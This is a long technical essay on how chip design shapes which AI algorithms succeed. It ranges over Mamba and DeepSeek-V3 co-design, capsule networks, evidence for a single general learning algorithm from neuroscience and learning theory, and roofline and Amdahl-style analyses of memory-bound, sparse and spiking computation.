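The values of a and b depend on the current word. This form allows two updates to be merged into one. For example, if the first update halves the state and adds 1, and the second halves it and adds 2, together they multiply the original state by 0.25 and add 2.5. A chip can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This procedure, called a scan, takes as few as ten rounds for 1,024 words. The updates of an ordinary recurrent network can't be merged like this because of the function f.

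Gu and Dao also had to fit the scan to the GPU's memory. Mamba's states are much larger than its inputs, so writing all of them to main memory would take too long. Their program keeps the states in the fast memory and writes out only the final results, which made it 20 to 40 times faster than a standard version of the scan. A year later, the GPU's design led the same two researchers to change the mathematics as well. They restricted the values that a could take so that the GPU could do most of the work as matrix multiplication. The core layer of the new version, Mamba-2, was two to eight times faster than the original's.

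The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its language model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 chip that NVIDIA had slowed down to comply with American export rules. Two H800s in the same machine exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, and the connections between machines are slower still. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao, Deng and colleagues explain how this affected the network's design. Many of its layers contain 256 specialised parts, called experts, and each word uses eight of them. If these were on eight different machines, the word's data would have to cross the slow connections to each one. DeepSeek therefore allowed each word to use experts on at most four machines, and used the faster connections within each machine to share the data. This limits the slow traffic, but a word can't always use the eight experts that would suit it best.

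DeepSeek also compressed the intermediate results that the model stores while generating text. They take about 70 kilobytes per word, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Adapting its algorithm to existing chips also showed DeepSeek what it wanted changed in future ones. Zhao and colleagues end with requests to chip makers, including more accurate addition for 8-bit arithmetic and a better link between a machine's internal and external connections.

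### Did capsule networks deserve to lose?

The examples of co-design show that hardware affects what researchers do. Hooker's claim is stronger, because it implies that better ideas lose to worse ones that suit the available hardware. She admits that this is difficult to test, since nobody can rerun the history of AI with different chips.

Measurements of capsule networks allow a rough test. If routing takes 75% of the running time, a chip that did the routing instantly would make the whole network only about four times faster. Zhang and colleagues calculated that their proposed design, which does the routing inside the memory, would be 2.44 times faster than a GPU. Two Princeton students, Nair and Jiang, did about as well with software alone. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (2018), they made training 2.2 times faster and the trained network 3.8 times faster,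 partly by correcting ordinary inefficiencies in the most popular PyTorch version, such as running eight separate convolutions where one would do. That version also calculated the error incorrectly, which suggests that some people who tried capsule networks weren't testing quite the right thing.

A fourfold handicap is serious for a student with one GPU, but it seems unlikely to stop a much better idea from succeeding. The computation used to train leading language models has grown by more than that in a single year. However, the handicap was measured on small networks, and routing takes a larger share of the time as networks grow. Barham and Isard also had a worse problem than slowness, because a network that doesn't fit in memory won't run at all.

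Capsule networks also seem to have had problems of their own. In the original paper, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) reported an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, which was about what the first convolutional networks tried on it had achieved. They blamed this partly on the network's tendency to account for everything in the picture, including a cluttered background. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, then tested five routing methods and found that they often did worse than setting the shares equally or at random. If so, routing, the step that GPUs ran so badly, may not have been useful.

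However, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues cite experiments in which capsule networks beat convolutional networks of similar size at recognising objects from new angles, and did much better on overlapping digits. Capsule networks were designed for these tasks. Researchers didn't give up on capsule networks immediately. By 2022 the total number of papers on them each year had levelled off, but the number at leading conferences was still rising.

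The case shows convincingly that a new kind of operation is difficult to try, but not that capsule networks would have succeeded on better hardware. It is also less relevant to general learning algorithms, because capsule networks, transformers and Mamba are all network designs that researchers normally train by backpropagation with gradient descent. Hardware has clearly influenced which designs succeed under that algorithm, but evidence that it has kept a better learning algorithm from succeeding is much harder to find. Equilibrium propagation is a possible example, but the argument for it depends on savings from machines that don't yet exist.

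### Good fit as a merit

Another objection is that an algorithm that runs well on cheap, widely available machines is better for that reason. Training the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 took about 1.72 million GPU hours (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025, *Beyond Moore's Law*). A method that took four times as long would have needed about 6.9 million, and Meta would have been right to reject it whatever its theoretical advantages.

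This is a good answer for a company that needs a model this year, but it doesn't settle which idea is more promising. Each new chip changes how well an algorithm fits the hardware, but not how many operations the algorithm needs. A method might need a quarter of its rival's operations but be unable to use the matrix units of an A100. If it therefore performs operations at a fifteenth of the rival's rate, it takes almost four times as long. On a chip that did both kinds of arithmetic equally fast, it would take a quarter of the time. A researcher who looked only at running times on the A100 would drop the method that needs fewer operations.

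Yazdanbakhsh, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the hardware lottery can also speed up progress, because it concentrates effort on methods that people can use immediately. Thousands of researchers who share the same chips and software can build on one another's work, as they did after GPUs revived neural networks. He worries that effort is now concentrating on transformers in the same way, at the expense of alternatives such as text diffusion, which gradually refines a whole passage instead of writing it word by word.

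Chip makers also adapt hardware to ideas, but they adapt it more readily to some ideas than to others. Pruning, for example, removes the weights that matter least from a network. A network that loses 90% of its weights needs only a tenth of the multiplications, but if the remaining weights are scattered irregularly, a chip that multiplies whole grids saves little or no time. Researchers kept working on pruning anyway, and Hooker wrote in 2020 that the first chips with some support for it were already on sale. Chip makers could see a market because pruning made the networks that companies already used cheaper to run, whereas a rival to those networks has no such customers. The hardware lottery therefore hinders improvements to the dominant approach less than it hinders replacements for it.

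### Proposals for a fairer lottery

Hooker first proposes improving software. She wants researchers to have an easy way to compare how an algorithm performs on several kinds of hardware, and languages that let them write a calculation once rather than separately for each chip. She also mentions chips whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture, although programming even a simple algorithm on them is still slow and painful.

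Yazdanbakhsh would like chips to combine fixed circuits for the most common operations with a flexible part for new ones, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient. He also calls for more variety in chip research, including the publication of failures, and wants anyone who proposes a new AI model to consider what hardware it needs. His most ambitious suggestion is to shorten hardware development from two or three years to a few months, so that chips can keep up with algorithms.

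Chen and colleagues agree that fixed circuits can't keep pace with AI, and they deny that either hardware or algorithms alone can drive progress. They set a target of making the training and running of AI systems 1,000 times more efficient within ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. Yazdanbakhsh speculates that co-design may be improving generative AI at the same rate. Chen's 29 co-authors include Tri Dao, who worked on FlashAttention and Mamba, and LeCun. LeCun hasn't necessarily changed his mind about testing algorithms first, since he could hold that view and still want hardware and algorithm researchers to work together.

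Most of these proposals would help with algorithms that somebody has already thought of. Faster chip development would do the most to change the order of the search. If a laboratory could get a new chip in three months, it could try an unusual algorithm on suitable hardware before committing years of work to either. Chen and colleagues expect AI design tools to cut the time from concept to prototype to months or even weeks. But a prototype still has to be made in a factory, and Hooker puts the cost of building a factory at $7 billion in 2017. Chips based on new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop.

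Flexible chips are possible sooner, but it isn't obvious who would pay for them. A customer who mainly runs transformers has little reason to buy a slower chip so that others can try different ideas. Hooker therefore argues for sustained public funding as well as private investment, and doubts that even the billions governments have already promised will be enough.

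## Whether there is one general learning algorithm to find

Looking for the general learning algorithm before choosing the hardware makes sense only if such an algorithm exists. People might instead rely on many specialised methods, such as one for seeing and another for language, each with its own hardware requirements. The main evidence for a single algorithm comes from the neocortex, the large outer part of a mammal's brain, which people use for perception, language and planning.

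### One circuit, repeated

In the 1950s the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single neurons in the touch area of the cat's cortex. Neurons stacked above one another responded to similar stimuli, and he called each vertical group a column. In 1978 he proposed that the local circuits of the cortex all process information in a similar way. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes his claim that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". He thought that understanding how one local circuit works would reveal a great deal about the others.

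Jeff Hawkins, whose brain-inspired theory LeCun dismissed, read this as the discovery of a common algorithm. But as Information Philosopher points out, Mountcastle claimed only that the processing was similar. Mountcastle's later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), is more cautious. It describes the circuits as basically alike within one large division of the cortex, but says that their cells, connections and way of processing may differ between divisions.

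The column has also done badly as a building block. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe three problems that have lasted for decades:

- Responses change abruptly about every half a millimetre, but under the microscope there is no boundary between one column and the next.
- Many areas aren't organised in columns. In the auditory cortex, for example, maps of sound features often occupy only some of the layers.
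- Columns vary between species and even between individuals. Rats have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, but these neurons don't form columns. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys that researchers examined lacked the columns that separate signals from the two eyes.

Two critics quoted in *The life of the cortical column* came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Other researchers want to replace the column with the canonical microcircuit, a typical pattern of connections between kinds of neuron that has no fixed boundaries. They derived this pattern from the visual cortex of cats, and Haueis and Margulies say it is still an open question whether all mammals share it. So a repeated circuit may well exist, but nobody has shown that it is the same everywhere. Even identical circuits could run different algorithms, just as identical processors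 can run a game and a spreadsheet.

### The rewired ferrets

A more direct way to test Mountcastle's idea is to give one part of the cortex the input of another, as researchers did with newborn ferrets. Signals from the ears normally reach the auditory cortex through a relay called the auditory thalamus. The researchers cut the fibres that carry sound to this relay and damaged one of the places where fibres from the eye usually end. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains that these two changes together lead fibres from the eye to grow into the relay. The auditory cortex then develops with signals from the eye, although nobody has operated on the cortex itself.

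In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neighbouring neurons prefer similar angles, and in some places the preferred angles are arranged around a point like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found the same kind of organisation in the rewired auditory cortex. Its neurons were as selective for angle as those in a normal visual cortex, but the map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in the normal visual cortex.

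The connections within the cortex had also changed. When the researchers injected a dye at one point, it marked about 12 separate patches of connected neurons in both the rewired cortex and the normal visual cortex, compared with four in a normal auditory cortex, though the patches in the rewired cortex tended to be larger than the visual ones. Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, had already found that the rewired neurons responded more weakly and slowly than normal visual neurons, and to larger regions of the scene.

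None of this shows whether the ferrets could see with their auditory cortex. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes a test in which researchers rewired only one half of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go right at a sound and left at a light shown to the normal half, then showed a light to the rewired half. If the ferrets had experienced this light as sound, they should have gone right, but they went left.

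The researchers also checked which part of the brain was responsible. Destroying the normal visual relay on the rewired side made little difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex left the animals much worse at responding to light and no worse at responding to sound. The animals could also use the new pathway to tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

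The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng saw a lesson for AI in these experiments. At the time, engineers designed separate features by hand for images, sound and text, such as a measure of the edges in each part of a picture. In a set of slides, Ng (2013) complained that this work was difficult and slow and required expert knowledge. He then cited Roe's experiment in support of what he called the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. If the auditory cortex can learn to see when it receives different data, a program might not need separate features for every task either. (Ng has also put the hypothesis more cautiously, as one algorithm or a small handful.)

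### What the auditory cortex may have known already

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept the results but doubt that the auditory cortex took on a new function. They point out that an animal can detect a light without using a map of angles, so the behaviour doesn't show that the map was useful. They also quote the original experimenters, who suggested that the main sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive, so the auditory cortex may have processed light the same way it already processed sound.

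They also argue more broadly for innate structure, saying that genes largely determine how the cortex is organised and that experience only strengthens or weakens existing connections. For example, they cite a study in which researchers destroyed the small patch of mouse cortex that handles a single whisker. Neighbouring neurons seemed to take over the job, but no more neurons responded to the whisker than before. Neurons that already responded to it became more responsive, and this happened only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on that one.

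This is a good objection to the idea that any piece of cortex can learn anything. It is a much weaker objection to the one-algorithm hypothesis, because Makin and Krakauer explain the ferret results by an operation that the two areas share. An operation that works on both light and sound would be valuable to AI researchers whether ferrets learn it or are born with it.

The bigger weakness is that seeing and hearing are rather similar problems. Nearby points in a picture tend to be related, as do nearby moments in a sound. An operation that exploits this could work for both senses and still be of little use for planning a journey or understanding a joke.

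### Several ways of learning in one brain

The cortex isn't the only part of the brain that learns. According to *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences*, a review of research on movement and speech, some neuroscientists assign a different principle of learning to each of three areas. Take somebody who is learning to throw darts:

- The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, learns from errors. If the dart lands to the left, the cerebellum corrects the movement to the right, whether or not the throw won any points.
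- The basal ganglia, deep inside the brain, learn from rewards. A burst of the chemical dopamine after a good throw makes the same action more likely next time.
- The cortex strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together, without needing either an error or a reward.

This division is probably too neat. *Unsupervised nonmotor learning in the human cerebellum* reports error signals in the cerebellum while people learned patterns without having to act or decide, and without receiving any feedback. The areas also work together. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review by researchers who study them, describes pathways between the cerebellum and the basal ganglia that bypass the cortex. Still, the brain seems to combine several learning procedures that depend on different circuits.

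Whether that is evidence against a single algorithm depends on what counts as a separate algorithm. Engineers train a language model first on prediction errors and later on rewards. These could be called two kinds of learning, but a chip does nearly the same work for both because both use backpropagation with gradient descent. The brain's procedures might likewise be variations on one method, or they might have little in common. A chip designer needs to know how many different patterns of arithmetic and memory access the machine has to support, not how many principles of learning a psychologist would list.

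### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that a general learning algorithm is impossible. According to the theorem, if every possible pattern in the world is equally likely, no learning algorithm can do better than random guessing on cases it hasn't seen.

For example, suppose there are four kinds of mushroom, each either safe or poisonous, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. You learn that the first three kinds are safe. That leaves two patterns, one in which the fourth kind is safe and one in which it is poisonous. If all 16 patterns were equally likely to begin with, the chance that the fourth kind is safe is still 50%, and no algorithm can predict it with better than 50% accuracy.

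*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the no free lunch theorem to argue for studying learning only in specific fields. It explains that this argument is weak because the theorem assumes all patterns are equally likely, which already implies that the cases you have seen contain no evidence about the others. Under that assumption, bread having been nourishing so far would be no reason to expect it to be nourishing tomorrow.

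The usual alternative is to expect simple patterns more often than complicated ones. Researchers measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A million zeros have a very short program ("print 0 a million times"), while a million coin tosses usually have none much shorter than the list of results. Suppose that each pattern gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity. If "all four safe" takes 3 bits to describe and "all safe except the fourth" takes 6, their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. The chance that the fourth mushroom is safe is then:

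(1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 1/64) = 8/9, or about 89%

The bit counts in the mushroom example are invented, but the method applies to any kind of data.

Very few of all possible patterns have a short description. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits can be shortened by more than 10 bits. If every pattern were equally likely, the world would therefore be almost entirely noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. If that is right, one algorithm can work well on very different problems.

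So the theorem rules out an algorithm that does well in every conceivable world, but not one that does well in ours. It also doesn't show that such an algorithm would be practical. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a laboratory couldn't run a method that relies on it directly.

### A general algorithm that is too slow to use

There is a general method that a computer really can run. Leonid Levin described it in 1973, and it works on any problem whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Levin search tries every possible program at once and divides the computer's time between them:

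1. List all programs in order of length.
2. Give each program of length l bits a share of 2⁻ˡ of the running time, so that a 3-bit program gets an eighth and a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth. (The programs have to be written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole.)
3. Whenever a program produces an answer, check it, and stop if it is right.

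If a program l bits long solves the problem in time t, Levin search finds a solution within about 2ˡ × t, plus the time for checking. For a 3-bit program that needs two seconds, that is about 16 seconds plus checking. The search requires no prior knowledge of the problem, and for any given program the factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem becomes. In that sense, Levin search is as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor.

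The constant is enormous. For a program that takes one second to run, the search takes:

| Length of the program | Factor | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 12 days |
| 30 bits | 1 billion | 34 years |
| 50 bits | 10¹⁵ | 36 million years |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years |

Fifty bits is about six letters of ordinary text, and few useful programs are that short. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a computer 1,000 times faster can find programs only 10 bits longer in the same time. A later method reduces the factor to about five by searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast. But it has to find the proof first, and the time this takes also grows exponentially with the proof's length.

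So McCarthy's missing idea has to be an algorithm that is efficient as well as general. Choosing hardware for Levin search would be pointless, because no possible chip would make it practical for programs of a useful length.

A head start does help. If a computer already has 40 of the 50 bits from an earlier problem, it only needs to find the other 10, and the factor falls from 10¹⁵ to about 1,000. One program that reused its earlier solutions this way learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, for any number of discs. Evolution may have given the brain a similar head start. A useful general algorithm probably needs some built-in expectations about the world, but few enough that it can still learn most of what people learn.

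### Whether today's recipe is already general

Some researchers think such an algorithm is already in use. The leading language models of 2026 are trained in broadly the same way. Engineers use backpropagation and gradient descent to train a transformer to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and gradient descent makes the better ones more likely.

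The best argument that transformers trained by gradient descent are a general learning algorithm is that little has to change from one ability to another. When Ng complained about hand-designed features, speech and vision specialists used quite different tools. Transformers now handle text, photographs, speech and computer code, and engineers mostly change the data and the scoring. A model that fails at a new task may have lacked the right data, so one failure doesn't show that the algorithm isn't general.

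The same reasoning can make the claim too easy to defend. People still choose the data, prepare the practice problems and decide what counts as a good answer. An engineer who needs months to write a scoring program for one kind of work is doing work much like the feature design that Ng wanted to abolish. It is easy to score a computer program that either passes its tests or doesn't, but much harder to score career advice. Levin search has the same limitation because it needs a quick way to check an answer, and people often have to learn without one.

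Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes a different objection. He thinks an intelligent system should keep learning from the results of its own actions, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. LeCun puts more emphasis on world models that learn from video, so the two disagree about what to build, even though both could be right.

It is hard to add continual learning to gradient descent, because new lessons can overwrite old ones. Imagine a network even simpler than the one in the first example, which estimates the price of a flat as one weight times the number of bathrooms plus another times the number of bedrooms. One flat has one bathroom and two bedrooms and sold for $300,000. Another has two bathrooms and one bedroom and sold for $200,000. The network starts with weights that are right for the first flat, and then trains on the second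 alone:

| | Bathroom weight | Bedroom weight | Estimate for first flat | Estimate for second flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 1.00 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| After training on the second flat alone | 0.60 | 0.80 | $220,000 | $200,000 |
| After training on both together | 0.33 | 1.33 | $300,000 | $200,000 |

The network has enough weights to get both prices right, but it will do so only if it keeps training on both flats. Companies avoid the problem by shuffling their training data, so that each update draws on many different examples. A system that learns as it goes can't shuffle in examples it hasn't encountered yet. It can store old examples and train on them again, but this takes extra memory and computation.

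Defenders of the recipe can reply that a model doesn't have to change its weights to learn. It can read a company's documents, write notes about what worked and consult them the next day. This is enough to learn a customer's preferences, but it may not be enough to learn a skill like playing the violin, which takes years of practice even with excellent notes. One fair test would be to give a system and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for a year, without letting engineers retrain the system, and compare how much each improves.

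Sutton's objection is stronger against a model with fixed weights than against the training recipe. A company could use gradient descent to train the model again every night on the day's experience mixed with older data. If this worked well enough, continual learning would improve the existing algorithm rather than replace it. If the model still forgot too much, or needed thousands of examples where a person needs two, the case for looking for another algorithm would be stronger.

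### What each answer means for the hardware

If today's recipe is general enough, the algorithm the laboratory was supposed to wait for already exists. Designers can then optimise chips to process large batches of examples by multiplying dense matrices, which are grids of numbers with few zeros to skip. When a model trains on 1,000 examples together, the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for many of them before updating it. Because most of the work is matrix multiplication, a more specialised chip becomes less risky.

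A system that changes its weights after every experience makes 1,000 small updates for 1,000 examples, and each update may read and rewrite many weights after very little arithmetic. This makes a chip that keeps its memory next to its processing units, as neuromorphic chips do, more attractive. If a system needs several learning procedures with little in common, a flexible processor may be a better choice than a chip that excels at only one of them.

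Continual learning can also use large batches. A company running a million copies of a model could collect an hour of their experience and train on it all at once, on the GPUs it already has. Small updates matter most for a machine that has to adapt immediately and on its own, such as a robot that damages a leg far from any data centre and has to learn to walk differently within a few steps.

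## What is lost when an algorithm runs on hardware not made for it

The robot with the damaged leg could in principle use any computer to learn to walk again. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out that one digital computer with the right program can do the work of any other, so nobody needs to design a different machine for each task, except for speed. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. Given enough time and memory, it produces the same outputs as the machine it imitates, or outputs as close as the programmer likes if that machine is analogue.

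Universality puts no limit on how long this takes or how much energy it uses. A person with a pencil and enough paper is also universal, but at one operation every ten seconds, they would need more than a billion years to do the 4 × 10¹⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers that a Rubin GPU can do in one second. People who hold any of the four views can accept universality and still disagree about how much extra time and energy an algorithm needs on the wrong machine.

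### Steps that have to wait for one another

The small network that prices flats needs nine operations for each estimate. Four multiplications and two additions or subtractions give A and B, and two more multiplications and an addition give the price. A single processor takes nine steps. Four processors can do the first four multiplications at once and finish in four steps, but any additional processors would have nothing to do.

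In general, let W be the total number of operations and D the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. With p processors, the number of steps T_p is at most:

T_p ≤ D + (W − D) ÷ p

This is Brent's bound. It holds because the operations can be sorted into D rounds, each needing only the results of earlier rounds. A round with w operations takes w ÷ p steps, rounded up, which is never more than 1 + (w − 1) ÷ p. Adding this up over all the rounds gives the formula. Brent (1974) was studying large arithmetic expressions and conceded that most expressions in real programs were small, but a layer of a modern neural network is an enormous expression.

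Here are the bounds for three invented algorithms that each do a billion operations:

| Processors | Longest chain of 1,000 | Longest chain of 10 million | Longest chain of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion steps | 1 billion steps | 1 billion steps |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 11 million | 1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |

A million processors make the first algorithm about 500,000 times faster, the second 100 times faster, and the third no faster. The second would run nearly as fast on 1,000 processors.

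Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes the same problem in terms of running time. If a fraction s of a program's time can't be shared among processors, then p processors make the whole program faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ p)

If 5% of a program's running time can't be split among processors, ten processors make the program 6.9 times faster, 1,000 make it 19.6 times faster, and no number can make it more than 20 times faster. For the same reason, instant routing would have made capsule networks only about four times faster.

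Brain simulation is an example of a long chain of steps, each of which can begin only when the previous one has finished. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to simulate the neurons under about one square millimetre of cortex. Each step usually advances the simulation by a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. A GPU takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start each kernel, according to a measurement on an older NVIDIA system, and one of the leading simulators needs four kernels per step. Starting the kernels alone therefore takes at least 10 microseconds per step, so the simulation can't run more than ten times faster than a real brain.

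At that speed, simulating 30 years of experience would take three years, however many GPUs the laboratory bought. This would be a serious obstacle to finding an algorithm that needs a childhood's worth of experience simulated in such short steps. But nobody knows whether learning needs steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and if a programmer found a way to use one kernel instead of four, the limit would rise to 40 times real time.

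Brent's bound also supports McCarthy's view that parallel machines offer only speed, since one processor can do the work of p processors in at most p times as many steps. But the bound makes an important simplification by assuming that every number is already where the processor needs it.

### The roofline model

Engineers often estimate the effect of moving data with the roofline model. An algorithm's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves between memory and the processing units. The fastest speed it can reach on a chip is:

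the smaller of peak speed and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph, the possible speed rises in a straight line with the number of operations per byte, then levels off at the peak. A Rubin has a peak speed of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 × 10¹² bytes per second. An algorithm therefore has to do about 208 operations per byte, the ratio of the two, to keep the arithmetic units busy.

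Multiplying a matrix of weights by a single list of inputs falls far short of this. The chip uses each 16-bit (two-byte) weight for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about one operation per byte. This limits the speed to at most 19.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.48% of the peak.

A less powerful machine can be better balanced. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a CPU that does 10¹² FLOP/s and moves 50 gigabytes per second, so it needs only 20 operations per byte to reach its peak. It could reach 5% of that peak on the same multiplication, but the Rubin would still be 384 times faster, compared with 4,000 times when both run at their peaks. An algorithm that wastes more than 99% of a GPU may still have no better machine to run on, so the wasted share is a poor measure of what it would gain from a different chip.

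The usual remedy is to share each fetch among a batch of examples. For a layer that connects 10,000 units to 10,000 others, the model gives these limits on a Rubin:

| Examples in the batch | Operations per byte | Share of peak speed | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5% | 10.4 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 | 4.8% | 1.0 microseconds |
| 100 | 98 | 47% | 0.11 microseconds |
| 1,000 | 833 | 100% | 0.05 microseconds |

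A batch of 100 examples takes hardly any longer than a single example, because in both cases the chip spends nearly all its time fetching weights. Above about 217 examples, the arithmetic takes longer than fetching the weights.

Real models behave much as the formula predicts. *PAPI* (2025) analyses a language model with 30 billion weights on an A100, which needs about 161 operations per byte. The model predicts several words ahead and processes eight words of each text together. With 16 texts (128 words at once), memory still limits the layers that hold most of the weights, and arithmetic becomes the limit at about 32 texts (256 words).

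Batching helps with only some parts of a transformer. To write the next word, the model must reread the stored keys and values for all the earlier words, and each text has its own. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights would need 68.7 gigabytes to store the keys and values for a text of about 128,000 words, five times as much as for its weights. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights needs only 17.2 gigabytes, because several attention heads share the same keys and values.

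The transformer suits accelerators better than almost any other design, but it fits them badly when it writes a single text. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes. A Rubin can read that much 1,200 times a second, so it can write at most 1,200 words a second, though its arithmetic units could handle about 250,000. Companies accept this because they can serve many customers at once and training runs much closer to the chip's peak arithmetic speed.

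### Learning from one example at a time

An algorithm that changes its weights after every example can't use batches in this way. In the first example of learning, a single update raised the estimate for a flat from $200,000 to about $253,000, when the true price was $300,000. If an identical flat came next, the error would be only about $47,000, so the correction would be smaller. A computer that processed both flats together would base both corrections on the original error of $100,000. It would be running a different algorithm, though the result might be just as good.

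If a network with a billion weights learns from one example at a time, the chip has to read every weight in the forward pass, read it again in the backward pass and write back the new value for each example. At two bytes each time, that is 6 gigabytes, which takes a Rubin chip 0.31 milliseconds. In a large batch, arithmetic would limit the chip's speed instead of memory traffic. Backpropagation takes about six operations per weight, so each example would take 1.5 microseconds. Learning from a billion examples would take an estimated 25 minutes in large batches and 3.6 days one at a time, about 208 times as long.

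More chips can recover some of this lost speed. If 100 GPUs each hold a hundredth of the weights, they can read the whole network 100 times faster than one GPU can. But they have to exchange results after every layer, and Senk and colleagues put the delay of a modern link between computers at about half a microsecond. For a network of 20 layers, 20 exchanges in each direction would take 20 microseconds per example. The laboratory could make learning about 15 times faster by buying more GPUs, but it would still be 13 times slower than on hardware made for the algorithm.

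Keeping the weights next to the processing units, as neuromorphic chips do, would avoid most of this penalty without requiring spikes or analogue circuits.

### Networks with few connections

A neuron in the brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. Researchers can imitate this with a sparse network, in which most weights are zero. As with pruning, a GPU benefits much from the zeros only if they follow a regular pattern.

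NVIDIA's GPUs support a pattern in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) reports that this makes computation nearly twice as fast, close to the most that removing half the weights could give. Scattered zeros are much less useful. According to *The Sparsity Roofline* (2023), small vision networks need only an eighth of the operations when 87.5% of their weights are zero, but on a GPU they could become only about 1.5 times faster before losing accuracy, so most of the possible eightfold gain was lost.

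In a more extreme test at OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They wanted networks that people could understand, and they found that the part of a sparse network responsible for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary one. But the sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary networks of similar ability.

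Part of this loss comes from the chip. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix units, which work on solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in its other units. Gao and colleagues found that the slower units were the faster choice only when fewer than 1% of the weights were left, whereas the ratio of the two speeds would put the threshold at about 6%.

Other inefficiencies would remain on any chip. Many units in the sparse networks stopped doing anything useful during training. The training method also has to calculate how every weight should change, including those currently at zero, to decide which to keep. GPUs therefore don't account for the whole factor of 100 to 1,000.

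Gao and colleagues also doubt that any chip could run scattered weights as efficiently as dense ones. A chip built for scattered weights would need extra wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, which would leave less room for arithmetic. If they are right, dense matrices have an advantage on any flat chip, so the disadvantage of sparse networks is not just bad luck in the hardware lottery.

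Even so, poor software caused some of the slowdown. *High Performance Unstructured SpMM Computation Using Tensor Cores* (2024) describes a program that reorders a sparse matrix so that the remaining weights fall into fewer blocks, which the matrix units can then process. On artificial test cases, it was up to 2,445 times faster than NVIDIA's library for sparse matrices. It also beat NVIDIA's library for ordinary matrices once 78% of the numbers were zero, which earlier researchers had thought impossible at that level. Anyone who had measured the slowdown from sparsity with the older sparse library would have badly overestimated how much of it the chip caused.

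### Spiking networks on ordinary chips

The square millimetre of cortex is also the best available test of how much slower spiking networks run on ordinary chips. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) gives its size as 77,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses. Several groups have simulated the same network on very different machines, and Senk and colleagues collected the results:

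| Machine | Year | Time to simulate one second | Energy per signal at a synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 computers with two CPUs each | 2018 | 2.5 seconds | 9.9 microjoules |
| One data-centre GPU | 2018 | 1.8 seconds | 0.47 microjoules |
| 576 SpiNNaker chips | 2019 | 1.0 seconds | 0.60 microjoules |
| One gaming GPU | 2023 | 0.27 seconds | 0.074 microjoules |
| 35 rearrangeable chips | 2023 | 0.05 seconds | 0.048 microjoules |

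The last machine uses 35 chips whose circuits its designers configured after manufacture for this kind of simulation. It was about five times faster than the best GPU, a single chip sold for gaming, and used a third less energy, which is a surprisingly small advantage for so many specialised chips.

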